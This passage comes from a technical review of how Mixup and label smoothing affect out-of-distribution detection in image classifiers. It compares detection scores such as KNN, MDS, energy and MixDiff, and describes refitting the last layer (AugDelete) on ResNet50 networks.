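Mixup is harder to analyse because it changes the image too. On the mixture itself, the push on the dominant class is λ − p, compared with 1 − p for a one-hot label on the same mixture. This is exact, but it concerns a mixed image, and a deployed classifier receives unmixed ones. To get a statement about the original image, Xiong and colleagues use an approximation of the Mixup loss from earlier work. If m is the top class and also the correct one, their approximation gives the reduction in its push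 as

$$\sum_{k \ne m} p_k \left[ 1 + p_m \log \frac{p_k}{p_m} \right].$$

According to their Proposition 4.1, this quantity is never negative, so a single Mixup step should raise the top logit no more than a plain step does. The claim fails for confident predictions. With two classes and p_m = 0.9, the formula gives 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × log(0.1/0.9)), which is about −0.098. In the two-class case, the quantity becomes negative once the probability of the correct class passes about 0.78, which happens on many training images for a well-trained classifier. They note in the supplement that the terms are close to zero for confident, correct predictions. This is true when the confidence is high enough, but a term close to zero can still be negative.

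The derivation also simplifies how the network's weights connect the logits by keeping only the gradient of the top logit, on the assumption that it is much larger than the rest. The gradients p_k − t_k sum to zero, so the correct logit's gradient is as large in magnitude as all the others combined. Each of the others may be tiny when there are hundreds of classes, but the simplification is poor when there are only two classes or when one wrong class is a close rival.

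Proposition 4.1 therefore holds for a step on the logits with label smoothing, but is only a rough guide for Mixup. It also covers only one step from the same starting weights. Real training takes many thousands of steps, and after the first one the two networks no longer have the same weights or predictions.

### When smaller logits make detection worse

Smaller logits do no harm if every input loses the same amount. Proposition 4.2 gives a condition under which they do. For an ID input, let s_ID be the largest logit after plain training and s′_ID the largest logit after training with soft labels. The proportional drops are

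$$r_{\text{ID}} = \frac{s_{\text{ID}} - s'_{\text{ID}}}{s_{\text{ID}}}, \qquad r_{\text{OOD}} = \frac{s_{\text{OOD}} - s'_{\text{OOD}}}{s_{\text{OOD}}}.$$

Xiong and colleagues show that if the drop is larger on in-distribution (ID) than on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and the ID logits are not negative, then AUROC for the maximum logit score can't rise. AUROC here is the probability that an ID input scores higher than an OOD input.

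Suppose plain training gives an ID image a top logit of 10 and an OOD image a top logit of 8, which ranks them correctly. If soft labels reduce the first by 40% and the second by 20%, the logits become 6 and 6.4, and the OOD image now looks more familiar. Reducing both by 20% would give 8 and 6.4 and keep the correct order.

The proof generalises this example. After the cuts, the ID image has the higher score only if

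$$s_{\text{OOD}} \le \frac{1 - r_{\text{ID}}}{1 - r_{\text{OOD}}}\, s_{\text{ID}}.$$

Here the fraction is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. An ID image that started with a score of 10 used to outscore every OOD image below 10, but now it outscores only those that started below 7.5. The further the fraction falls below 1, the more pairs of ID and OOD images can change order.

This is mathematically correct, but the proof assumes that the drop is one fixed percentage for every ID image and another for every OOD image. Xiong and colleagues extend it to drops that vary between images, provided the smallest ID drop exceeds the largest OOD drop. Real images are unlikely to meet this condition, and a larger average drop on ID inputs isn't enough to satisfy it.

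AUROC can rise even when top logits fall by a larger average percentage on ID inputs than on OOD inputs. For example, two ID images might have top logits of 10 and 20, and two OOD images 12 and 5. The ID image has the higher logit in three of the four ID–OOD pairs, so AUROC is 75%. If the ID logits fall to 9 and 10 (drops of 10% and 50%) and the OOD logits to 8.4 and 5 (30% and 0%), the average drop is 30% on ID inputs and 15% on OOD inputs. The ID image now has the higher logit in all four pairs, so AUROC rises to 100%.

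Percentage drops also depend on where the zero of the logits lies. If an ID logit falls from 10 to 8 and an OOD logit from 8 to 6.2, the OOD logit has the larger percentage drop (22.5% against 20%). Adding 100 to all four numbers gives the ID logit the larger percentage drop, without changing any ranking within either network.

On ImageNet200, Xiong and colleagues found that label smoothing and "mixup" lowered the largest logit by a greater percentage on ID images than on OOD images. Two augmentations that don't change the labels (random erasing, and random colour and geometric changes) had little effect on it. Here too "mixup" includes CutMix, so this measurement doesn't isolate Mixup.

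The measurement fits the lower AUROC they found, but it nearly restates that result. When the largest logit falls by a greater proportion on ID than on OOD inputs, a score built on that logit will usually separate them less well. Why ID inputs lose more is still an open question. The one-step argument can't answer it, because no OOD images are used in training and their logits change only through the weights that ID images have altered.

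Mixup may restrain the logits by acting on the features that mark an image as a clear example of its class. Familiar images have many such features and would be fully affected, while unfamiliar images have fewer and would be affected less. This would also connect the two explanations. Shrinking all of an image's logits by the same factor has the same effect as raising the softmax temperature, so it also raises the entropy, by an amount that depends on how far apart the logits were initially. Neither group tested this idea directly.

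### How mixed images score

In a separate experiment, Xiong and colleagues treated mixtures as a third group of inputs. They measured how well the maximum logit score separates ID images from mixed images, and mixed images from OOD images, for mixtures ranging from almost clean to half-and-half.

Mixed images became easier to tell from in-distribution images and harder to tell from out-of-distribution images as the mixing became more even. A half-and-half blend of images from two familiar classes scores much like a photograph of something unknown. The researchers conclude that such blends can stand in for out-of-distribution images during training.

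They also conclude that Mixup training makes ID and mixed images harder to separate. (The sentence reporting the result refers to mixed and OOD images instead, probably by mistake, since the conclusion drawn from it is about ID and mixed images.) They reason that because mixed images score like OOD images, a network that is worse at separating ID from mixed images will probably also be worse at separating ID from OOD images.

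Mixup labels an equal blend of a cat image and a dog image as 50% cat and 50% dog, with zero probability for every other class. This trains the network to treat the blend as certainly belonging to the known classes. The label's entropy is only 0.69 nats, compared with 2.30 for ten equally likely classes. Mixup therefore rewards a fairly definite answer on images whose scores resemble those of unknown objects.

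Any conclusion about OOD images drawn from mixtures is still an inference. Mixtures and OOD images can have similar scores for different reasons, and a blend of two photographs has little in common with a close-up of a texture, for example. A change in how the network scores blends need not apply to every kind of OOD input, which may be one reason results vary so much between test sets.

### A comparison with label smoothing

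If soft labels cause the harm, label smoothing should do similar harm without mixing any images. It did on ImageNet200, where it lowered average AUROC from 87.0 to 84.0. The two augmentations that change images without softening labels each lowered it only to about 86.8.

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, show that Mixup contains a form of label smoothing. Let θ be the larger of λ and 1 − λ, with average θ̄, and let x̄ and ȳ be the average training image and label. Every Mixup example can then be rewritten as

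$$\tilde{x} = \bar{x} + \bar{\theta}(x - \bar{x}) + \delta, \qquad \tilde{y} = \bar{y} + \bar{\theta}(y - \bar{y}) + \varepsilon,$$

where x is the dominant image, y is its label, and δ and ε are random disturbances that average to zero. Mixup shrinks each image towards the average image and each label towards the average label, then adds noise to both. With equally common classes, shrinking the label this way is the same as label smoothing with strength 1 − θ̄.

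Under the formula for x̃, the network trains on shrunken images but receives unshrunken ones at test time, so even an ordinary ID photograph differs systematically from its training inputs. Carratino and colleagues found that applying the same shrinkage to test images improved accuracy and calibration, but they didn't test detection.

The rewriting also lets us compare the strength of Mixup's smoothing with that of ordinary label smoothing. At α = 0.2, the larger share averages 0.90, so the smoothing inside Mixup has a strength of about 0.10. Xiong and colleagues used almost the same strength, β = 0.1, for label smoothing on ImageNet200. Label smoothing lowered average AUROC there by 3.0 points and Mixup alone lowered it by only 0.5, so the average amount of softening doesn't determine the size of the drop.

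The noise terms may explain the difference. Mixup softens a label when a second image is visible in the mixture, so the network can learn to make soft predictions on visibly mixed images and stay fairly confident on clean ones. Label smoothing provides no such cue because it softens the labels of clean images. This is a conjecture, and the comparison doesn't hold everywhere. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing lowered AUROC by about one point on both near-OOD and far-OOD data, much less than the combination of Mixup and CutMix did.

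Results for different smoothing strengths also count against a simple reading of the logit argument. On ImageNet200, the average AUROC with the maximum logit score was:

| Smoothing strength β | Average AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.01 | 86.37 |
| 0.10 | 84.00 | 86.87 |
| 0.25 | 84.54 | 86.45 |
| 0.50 | 84.72 | 86.51 |
| 0.95 | 81.30 | 75.30 |

In the one-step formula, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the reduction in the push on the top logit five times as large. Over that range, detection didn't get worse and if anything improved slightly, contrary to the supplement's remark that stronger smoothing causes larger losses. The size of the reduction is therefore a poor guide to the loss in AUROC. This agrees with Proposition 4.2, where only the difference between ID and OOD inputs matters.

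In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) explain how an apparently uniform change to the labels can have an uneven effect. Selective classification means rejecting ID inputs that the classifier is likely to get wrong. The team trained networks on ImageNet and Cityscapes street scenes, varying only the smoothing strength and leaving out Mixup and CutMix because both alter the labels. Smoothing consistently made errors harder to identify from the networks' confidence. On ImageNet, when the team required an error rate of 1% among accepted images, the smoothed networks could accept almost none.

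Their explanation uses the same gradient. Suppose that a prediction has a true probability q of being correct, because some images are ambiguous or hard. Averaged over such images, the target for the predicted class is q in plain training and (1 − β)q + β/C with smoothing. Smoothing reduces the push on the top logit by the difference,

$$\beta\left(q - \frac{1}{C}\right).$$

With ten classes and β = 0.1, this is 0.09 for a prediction that is certain to be right, 0.04 for one that is right half the time, and zero at q = 0.1. Smoothing therefore restrains the logit most when the prediction is most likely to be right. If the network fitted the softened labels equally well everywhere, its predictions would keep the same ranking by confidence, but Xia and colleagues point out that this can't be assumed.

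This result concerns wrong answers on known classes, and q cannot apply to an OOD input because such an input has no right answer. The result still shows that softening every label by the same rule can change the ranking. The pattern resembles the one Xiong and colleagues measured, in which scores are held down most for the inputs that should score highest.

### What temperature scaling can repair

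Mixup alters confidence, and fitting a temperature after training can correct the average confidence on in-distribution (ID) inputs. This correction matters to anyone who reads the softmax output as a probability. It helps detection much less, because the same temperature applies to every input.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the AUROC or FPR95 of the maximum logit score, because dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps the images' largest logits in the same order. In the invented example above, the largest logits for the ID and OOD images ended at 6 and 6.4. Dividing by T = 0.73, the value fitted for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, gives 8.2 and 8.8, so the OOD image still scores higher.

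With two classes, MSP has the same limitation. It depends only on the gap d between the two logits:

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}.$$

A larger gap gives a higher confidence at every T, so changing T never changes the order. The entropy of a two-class output also depends only on this gap, so its order is fixed too.

With three or more classes, a temperature can reorder inputs by MSP. Compare an input with logits (3, 2, −10), which has one close rival, and another with logits (3, 1.2, 1.2), which has two more distant ones:

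| Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, −10) | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| (3, 1.2, 1.2) | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The second input has higher confidence than the first at T = 1 but lower confidence at T = 2. Raising the temperature gives more weight to the number of rival classes and less to the closest rival. The order of energy scores can also change with temperature, even with two classes, if the temperature is applied inside the score's sum.

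Temperature can therefore help or harm softmax-based detection in a many-class network. There is no particular reason to expect a temperature fitted for calibration to help, because the fitting uses only ID images and aims to match confidence to accuracy. A temperature for detection should be chosen by its effect on separate OOD validation images.

Scaling each input's logits by a different amount is more flexible than scaling them all equally. Logit normalisation does this by dividing each input's logits by their overall size. Large logits shrink the most, so the ranking of inputs can change. Xia and colleagues found that this largely removed the harm that label smoothing did to selective classification. They tested it for catching wrong answers, so the result doesn't establish that it would restore OOD detection after Mixup.

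There is also evidence that Mixup loses information about confidence that no single temperature can restore. *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* compares plain training with Mixup on four image datasets, using four sizes of ResNet and three values of α. Mixup had lower calibration error in nearly 60% of the comparisons before temperature scaling, but higher error in nearly 82% afterward.

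To find the cause, they tested the effects of mixing labels and mixing images separately. One variant mixed only the labels, while another mixed only the images and kept the one-hot label of the first image. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the calibration error after scaling was 0.79% with plain training, 1.64% with mixed labels only, and 0.46% with mixed images only. Soft labels were the harmful part in this test, which measured calibration and included no OOD inputs.

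Removing the soft labels also removed most of the accuracy gain. On CIFAR-100, full Mixup at α = 1 raised accuracy by an average of 3.55 points across the four networks, while mixing only the images raised it by 0.18 points.

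## Choosing a detection score for a Mixup-trained network

Someone with a Mixup-trained classifier can't change the soft labels it was trained on, but can choose which detection score to compute from it. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, Mixup lowered the average AUROC of the energy score by 15 points and raised that of the nearest-neighbour score (KNN) by almost 2 points. A ranking of scores on networks trained without Mixup may therefore be a poor guide to which score to use on a network trained with it.

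### Eleven methods compared on CIFAR-10

In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked whether Mixup helps other scores as much as it helps their own, HCM. They trained ResNet-18 networks with and without Mixup and tested them on six OOD sets. The near-OOD sets were CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD sets were MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), a collection of textures, and Places365 (scene photographs).

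Three of the older methods are new here. fDBD measures how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes. NCI compares the features with the weight vectors of the last layer. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, in this case five. The table gives averages over the six OOD sets:

| Method | Computed from | AUROC without Mixup | AUROC with Mixup | Change | FPR95, without → with |
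|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCM | its own output layer | 85.04 | 90.30 | +5.26 | 69 → 36 |
| MDS | features | 89.55 | 91.31 | +1.76 | 41 → 38 |
| KNN | features | 91.08 | 92.81 | +1.73 | 31 → 28 |
| Deep ensemble | softmax of five networks | 90.20 | 91.16 | +0.96 | 30 → 28 |
| ViM | features and logits | 88.41 | 88.67 | +0.26 | 45 → 47 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | softmax, repeated runs | 88.40 | 86.61 | −1.79 | 36 → 24 |
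| MSP | softmax | 88.05 | 84.44 | −3.61 | 37 → 78 |
| NCI | features and last-layer weights | 90.49 | 82.04 | −8.45 | 39 → 68 |
| Energy | logits | 88.74 | 73.40 | −15.34 | 41 → 88 |
| ODIN | softmax, adjusted input | 87.30 | 66.35 | −20.95 | 46 → 88 |
| fDBD | features and class boundaries | 76.30 | 20.49 | −55.81 | 68 → 100 |

These are the published averages, except for the AUROC of KNN. Its published values, 91.26 and 93.80, don't match the results for the six sets, which average 91.08 and 92.81. The gain is therefore 1.73 points, about the same as for the Mahalanobis score (MDS), instead of the published 2.54. A few of the published FPR95 averages also differ from the averages of the six results, by at most 1.5 points.

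Among the scores that need only one ordinary network, KNN and MDS were the two that gained clearly, and neither uses the last layer. fDBD and NCI also start from the features, but they depend on the last layer's weights too, and both lost heavily. fDBD, for example, uses the boundaries between classes, where two classes have equal logits. ViM combines the features with the logits and stayed level on average, though its AUROC fell on both near-OOD sets. Whether a score uses the last layer seems to be a better guide to how Mixup affects it than whether it is called feature-based.

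KNN is steadier than MDS. Its AUROC rose on all six OOD sets, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The MDS average combines a gain of 7.2 points on MNIST with a loss of 4.4 on textures, and on the near-OOD sets MDS's AUROC hardly changed while its FPR95 worsened by four to six points. However, KNN is slower than MSP, taking 0.51 to 0.66 milliseconds per image in Choi and colleagues' timings, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 for MSP.

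The comparison covers one small architecture and one training set, and it doesn't include the networks' accuracy, so a poor classifier could have caused some of the drops. Choi and colleagues also describe mixing both pairs of images and 20 images at once, but they don't state which they used to test the older scores. Mixing 20 images would be much stronger than ordinary Mixup, which might help explain why energy lost 15 points here, while mild Mixup on ImageNet200 lowered the closely related maximum logit score (MLS) by only half a point.

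### How MSP lost 4 points of AUROC and doubled its FPR95

Mixup did fairly little harm to MSP's AUROC, but it raised MSP's FPR95, the share of OOD images accepted at the usual threshold, from 37% to 78%.

The two measures can differ this much because FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring ID images. Suppose that 90% of ID images score above every OOD image, while the other 10% score above only a fifth of the OOD images. AUROC is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, which looks good. But a threshold low enough to accept 95% of ID images must include half of the low-scoring 10%, so it also accepts 80% of the OOD images, giving an FPR95 of 80%.

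Mixup may have produced a tail like this by making the network unsure about a minority of familiar images. Choi and colleagues don't publish the score distributions that would confirm it, but their MNIST results are consistent with it. AUROC fell from 90.67 to 85.25, while FPR95 rose from 24% to 87%. If a tail is the cause, Mixup would hurt detection much less for an operator who can tolerate rejecting 10% of familiar images. It's worth computing the share of accepted OOD images at two or three thresholds before giving up on MSP.

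Monte Carlo dropout's AUROC got slightly worse, but its FPR95 improved from 36% to 24%. This is odd, because the method averages softmax outputs from the same kind of network that gave MSP an FPR95 of 78%. Someone should replicate the result before relying on it.

### What an AUROC below 50% means

After Mixup, fDBD had an average AUROC of 20.49%, below the 50% expected from guessing. It rated a random OOD image as more likely to be ID than a random ID image about four times in five. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the average to 79.51%, higher than the 76.30% that fDBD reached without Mixup.

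Reversing the score's sign isn't a safe fix, though. An engineer would need OOD images to discover that the score had flipped, and it may not flip for every kind of OOD input. After Mixup, ODIN had an AUROC of 39.11% on SVHN and 79.00% on Places365, so reversing the sign would raise the first to 60.89% but lower the second to 21.00%.

The 56-point drop for fDBD is also weak evidence about Mixup, because the baseline was already poor. Without Mixup, fDBD was among the best scores on the two near-OOD sets but reached only 57.27% on textures and 62.86% on Places365. Such uneven results on a plain network suggest a problem with how the score was set up.

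### HCM and why Mixup might suit it

HCM changes the network's output as well as the score. Instead of logits, the network produces a magnitude R̂ and a direction vector d̂ with one entry per class, and the product R̂d̂ is its prediction. Choi and colleagues train it with squared error to match the label. The true direction always has length 1, but the predicted one can have any length, and the difference gives the uncertainty:

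$$u(x) = \hat R(x)\,\bigl|\,\lVert \hat d(x) \rVert_2 - 1\,\bigr|.$$

A high u marks an unfamiliar input, so the detection score is −u. The network's output vector is shorter when the class is uncertain. For example, if an image is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, squared error is smallest when the network predicts (0.5, 0.5), the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1). This vector has length 0.71, compared with 1 for either label.

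Choi and colleagues prove that the prediction error is at least u(1 − ε), where ε is small if the error in the magnitude is small compared with the error in the direction. A large u then guarantees a large error. However, the prediction error here is the distance to the correct label, and an OOD input has no correct label among the known classes, so the guarantee doesn't apply to OOD detection.

The paper adds Mixup because one-hot labels push every prediction towards a single class, which limits how much uncertainty HCM can express, whereas Mixup supplies labels that lie between the classes. But under the paper's own definitions, the mixed label (0.7, 0.3) has magnitude 0.76 and direction (0.92, 0.39), which has length 1. A network that fitted this mixture perfectly would therefore have u = 0, the same as for a clear photograph of a cat. Mixup may still help because of how real networks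 miss their targets, but the geometry alone doesn't explain the gain.

HCM's gain with Mixup appeared on all six OOD sets, but its size is uncertain. The paper's text gives improvements of 6.38 points in AUROC and 37.67 in FPR95, while its tables list 5.26 and 27.29. Subtracting the tables' FPR95 averages gives 32.93. HCM also had more room to improve than any other method except fDBD. With Mixup, its AUROC reached 90.30, slightly below that of KNN without Mixup. HCM requires a new output layer and further training, so KNN is simpler to use with an existing classifier.

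### The torchvision networks, score by score

Xiong and colleagues provide a similar comparison on ImageNet, with the two generations of torchvision weights for ResNet50. Besides MLS and KNN, they tested ASH, which removes many of an image's smaller feature values before it computes a logit score, and NNGuide, which combines the energy score with nearest neighbours:

| Score | AUROC, v1 → v2 | FPR95, v1 → v2 |
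|---|---|---|
| MLS | 83.02 → 72.84 | 53.02 → 84.75 |
| ASH | 83.97 → 53.53 | 49.62 → 90.59 |
| NNGuide | 86.68 → 65.77 | 44.81 → 72.07 |
| KNN | 80.64 → 79.91 | 52.50 → 55.09 |

On the v1 network, NNGuide had the highest AUROC of the four scores and KNN had the lowest. On v2, KNN had the highest, 7 points above the next best score and 14 points above NNGuide. The top score in a benchmark based on v1 weights could therefore be one of the worst for a v2 network.

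NNGuide did badly on v2 even though it looks at the features. Its formula shows why:

$$S_{\text{NNGuide}}(x) = S_{\text{energy}}(x)\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} S_{\text{energy}}(x_i)\cos\bigl(f(x_i), f(x)\bigr),$$

where x₁, …, x_k are the nearest training images. The energy of the test image multiplies everything else, so any damage to the logits passes straight into the score.

The other changes in the v2 recipe also affect this table, but the ingredient-by-ingredient experiments on ImageNet200 support the same conclusion, since no single ingredient changed KNN's AUROC by more than about one point. The far-OOD gain that Xiong and colleagues found for KNN on CIFAR-10 also agrees with Choi and colleagues' results.

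Switching to KNN reduced the damage on ImageNet but did not eliminate it. The best score had an AUROC of 86.68 and an FPR95 of 44.81% on v1, compared with 79.91 and 55.09% on v2. On CIFAR-10, however, Choi and colleagues' best single-network score was better with Mixup than without it. Changing the score may therefore be enough to offset the damage for one classifier but not for another.

### Why features change less than logits

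Xiong and colleagues found that label smoothing and mixing affect the logits most, and they describe the effect as fading on its way back into the feature layers. They offer this as an observation and don't derive it. The structure of the last layer suggests an explanation. The logits are z = Wf + b, so the gradient on them, p − t (probabilities minus label), gives the features a gradient of

$$ \frac{\partial L}{\partial f} = W^{\top}(p - t).$$

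A soft label therefore affects the logits directly but the features only through the weights W. On CIFAR-10, a standard ResNet-18 turns 512 features into 10 logits, so many different feature vectors produce the same logits and fit the label equally well. The features can still contain information that separates familiar from unfamiliar images even when the logits no longer do.

KNN is also unaffected by damage that Mixup does only to the lengths of feature vectors, because it scales every vector to length 1. Suppose a network has two features and two classes, and each logit equals one feature. A familiar image has features (8, 1) and an unfamiliar one has (5, 5), so MLS ranks them correctly, 8 against 5. If Mixup shrinks the first to (4, 0.5) and the second only to (4.5, 4.5), MLS ranks the unfamiliar image higher. Both vectors still point in their original directions. If the training images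 of the first class lie close to the first axis, then after scaling, the familiar image is still near them and the unfamiliar one is still far away.

Mixup could also change the directions of the feature vectors, and KNN would not be protected against that. Such changes may account for part of the small loss on the v2 network.

### Gaussian scores and the number of images per class

MDS did well in Choi and colleagues' comparison, but Pinto and colleagues got mixed results with a score of this type. They modelled the features of each class as a Gaussian with its own covariance matrix. The score was competitive on CIFAR-10, sometimes slightly better than their energy-like score, but very poor on CIFAR-100. The paper gives no figures for either dataset and doesn't single out the Mixup networks, so this is a warning about the score in general.

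Pinto and colleagues blame the inversion of large covariance matrices. They tried the usual remedies, such as adding small values to the diagonal or keeping only the main directions of variation, but the results depended heavily on the settings, and they found no clear way to choose those settings.

CIFAR-100's small classes probably contributed. Each class has 500 training images, but the WideResNet has 640 features, so a covariance matrix estimated from one class has a rank of at most 499 and can't be inverted. CIFAR-10 avoids this problem because it has 5,000 images per class. Standard MDS usually avoids it too, because it uses a single covariance matrix pooled across classes. For a dataset with few images per class, the pooled version is a better choice, and KNN is another option because it needs no matrix inversion.

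They also compared the scores that use only the network's outputs. Entropy and the energy-like score performed similarly in most cases, and MSP was often slightly worse. On the Mixup networks, however, entropy did better. Choi and colleagues found a similar gap on their Mixup networks between energy (73.40) and the softmax score MSP (84.44).

### MixDiff, which mixes images at test time

A detection score can also use mixing on a network trained without Mixup. *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (Lee, Byun and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such score, MixDiff, for models that run behind a remote interface. Users of these models see the outputs but not the features, so they can't compute a KNN score.

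The idea is that a mistaken resemblance is more fragile than a real one. In one of their examples, a model confidently classifies a photograph of a train as a bus, and "train" is not among its classes. When they mix in a picture of a camel, the evidence for "bus" largely disappears. The same camel mixed into a photograph of a real bus does much less harm. MixDiff measures this difference in four steps:

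1. Classify the test image x and note the predicted class.
2. Take a few labelled images of that class, mix each with an auxiliary image aᵢ at a mixing weight λᵣ, average the model's outputs, and compute a detection score S*ᵢᵣ from the average.
3. Mix the test image with the same auxiliary image at the same weight and compute its score.
4. Subtract the score in step 2 from the score in step 3, average the differences over N auxiliary images and R mixing weights, and add the result to the ordinary score of the unmixed image:

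$$S_{\text{new}}(x) = S(x) + \frac{\gamma}{RN}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[S\bigl(\lambda_r x + (1-\lambda_r)a_i\bigr) - S^{*}_{ir}\Bigr].$$

The constant γ sets the weight of the comparison. If the network's confidence drops more for the test image than for the real examples of its class, the bracket is negative and the image looks less familiar.

Lee and colleagues tested MixDiff on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text descriptions. They used five benchmarks in which some classes from CIFAR or Tiny ImageNet served as OOD data, and tuned the settings on a separate dataset. MixDiff raised average AUROC from 87.5 to 88.9 for MSP, from 89.1 to 90.0 for entropy, from 87.2 to 87.8 for energy and from 88.8 to 89.3 for MLS. On text, where they joined two sentences instead of mixing them, the gains were smaller, at 0.3 to 0.4 points.

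MixDiff depends on comparing the test image with real examples of the predicted class. With only the mixed test image, entropy did no better than without MixDiff (89.0 against 89.1), and replacing the examples of the predicted class with random ID images gave the same result. The main drawback is that MixDiff needs N × R extra runs of the model for every test image, although two extra runs were enough for some improvement on CIFAR-100. The scores for the labelled examples can be computed in advance if the auxiliary images stay the same.

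These experiments don't show whether MixDiff works on a Mixup-trained network. Mixup trains a network so that its output for a blend of two images is close to a blend of its outputs for each image. If the match were exact, the output for a mixture could be calculated from the outputs for the separate images, and mixing would add no information. MixDiff might still help, because a version that blends CLIP's internal features, where the response is closer to linear, improved detection with the entropy score by the same 0.9 points. Anyone who wants to use MixDiff with a Mixup-trained classifier should test the combination first.

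### A rule for choosing

KNN is a good first choice if the features are available, because it held up best across the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet comparisons. MDS is a reasonable second candidate, provided that it is also tested on near-OOD images, where Mixup worsened its FPR95. ODIN, ASH, NNGuide, NCI and fDBD all did much worse on the networks trained with mixing, so good results on a network trained without mixing are not a reason to use them.

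If only the outputs are available, entropy and MSP are worth trying before energy, and the scores should be judged by FPR95 as well as AUROC. MixDiff is an option if the system can run the network several times per image. A user who has the logits but not the features could also ask the network's owner to refit the last layer, a remedy Xiong and colleagues call AugDelete.

A detector that already uses MLS or energy may not need replacing if the Mixup was mild (α around 0.2), so it is worth testing on the trained network before switching to another score.

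The evidence for the rule comes only from photographs and two ResNet architectures, and only Choi and colleagues' comparison tests many scores while changing nothing but Mixup. KNN also needs a lot of storage on large datasets. Storing 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Keeping a random subset reduces the storage but changes the distances to the nearest neighbours, so the threshold has to be set again.

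## Refitting the last layer of a Mixup-trained network

Xiong and colleagues propose AugDelete, which changes the network rather than the detection score. It retrains only the last layer, this time without mixing or label smoothing. On torchvision's ResNet50-v2, it raised the average AUROC of the maximum logit score (MLS) from 72.84 to 83.08, about the same as the older v1 network's 83.02. FPR95 recovered less, so at the usual threshold the retrained network still accepts more OOD images than v1 does.

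### The procedure

AugDelete requires the network's weights and labelled training images. It keeps the feature extractor (every layer before the last) and changes only W and b in the last layer, z = Wf + b.

1. Freeze the feature extractor and run each training image through it once, with no mixing or other augmentation. Store the features with the image's one-hot label y.
2. Starting from the existing W and b, train the linear layer on the stored features with ordinary cross-entropy. For one image and learning rate η, a gradient step is

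$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\,(y-p)f^{\top}, \qquad b \leftarrow b + \eta\,(y-p),$$

where p is the vector of softmax probabilities.

3. Replace the old layer with the new one, then recompute every detection score that uses the logits or the last-layer weights, along with its threshold.

In their supplement, Xiong and colleagues give the settings as 15 epochs with a learning rate that starts at 0.01. Refitting takes little compute because the feature extractor, which does nearly all the computing, runs once per image instead of 15 times. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the last layer has 2,048 × 1,000 weights and 1,000 biases, about 2 million numbers in all.

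In tests on ResNet50 and Swin-T (a vision transformer), refitting the last layer on 10% of the ImageNet training images brought most of the gain in AUROC, and 20–30% brought all of it. The 10% subset has about 128 images per class, and its ResNet50 features take up about 1 gigabyte. Ten percent of CIFAR-100 would be only 50 images per class, so these percentages may not carry over to smaller datasets. The published curves show only AUROC, so anyone who uses a subset would need to check accuracy separately.

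If the stored features separate the training classes perfectly, the one-hot loss keeps falling as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum. The refitted layer then depends on the number of epochs and the weight decay.

### Results on ResNet50-v2

The supplement gives near-OOD and far-OOD results for each score. Arrows run from the original v2 network to the refitted one:

| Score | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 |
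|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLS | 69.20 → 78.69 | 86.00 → 70.05 | 76.47 → 87.47 | 83.49 → 56.18 |
| Energy | 54.39 → 76.84 | 89.23 → 72.46 | 51.36 → 86.82 | 90.72 → 58.72 |
| MSP | 72.53 → 77.64 | 82.21 → 66.92 | 81.48 → 85.58 | 72.28 → 53.98 |
| ASH | 54.75 → 76.50 | 90.01 → 72.32 | 52.32 → 86.90 | 91.16 → 57.91 |
| NNGuide | 61.16 → 71.38 | 82.25 → 70.84 | 70.37 → 83.71 | 61.89 → 45.60 |
| KNN | 70.76 (unchanged) | 73.48 (unchanged) | 89.07 (unchanged) | 36.71 (unchanged) |
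| MLS on v1, for comparison | 76.46 | 67.84 | 89.58 | 38.20 |

Average AUROC over near-OOD and far-OOD rose from 53.53 to 81.70 for ASH and from 65.77 to 77.54 for NNGuide. KNN stayed at 79.91 because it uses only the frozen features. Accuracy fell from 80.92% to 80.31%, about six more errors per 1,000 images.

Refitting the last layer lowered the average FPR95 of MLS from 84.75% to 63.11%, still above v1's 53.02%. Nearly all of the remaining gap is on far-OOD images, of which the refitted network accepts 56% and v1 accepts 38%. With MLS on both networks, the refitted one correctly classifies about 41 more of every 1,000 ID images than v1, but it also accepts about 101 more of every 1,000 OOD images.

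On this network, refitted MLS has an AUROC 8 points higher than KNN's on near-OOD images. But KNN accepts fewer far-OOD images (37%, compared with 56% for refitted MLS), so an operator who mainly expects far-OOD inputs would do better to keep the old layer and use KNN.

A third option is GEN, a form of entropy that uses only the softmax probabilities. Refitting the v2 network's last layer raised GEN's average AUROC only from 82.46 to 83.10, so GEN is worth testing before refitting. Xiong and colleagues don't report its FPR95, though, and AUROC alone isn't enough to recommend it.

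Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, independently confirm the damage to the v2 network. They tested 21 detection methods on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. The torchvision v2 network had an average AUROC of 74.33, compared with 89.07 for the original ResNet-50. They did not refit any last layers, though, and the AugDelete results appear to come only from the group that proposed it.

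Their calibration figures help explain why refitting raised the energy score's average AUROC so much, from 52.88 to 81.83. They list a calibration error of 41% for the v2 network, whose accuracy is 81%. Overconfidence can contribute at most 19 points to that error, so the network must be underconfident on many images. If it is underconfident throughout, its average confidence is about 40%. MSP is the top class's share of the sum inside the energy score, so the other 999 classes would supply about 60% of that sum on average. Refitting with one-hot labels should raise the top class's share, which brings the energy score closer to MLS.

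### Other architectures

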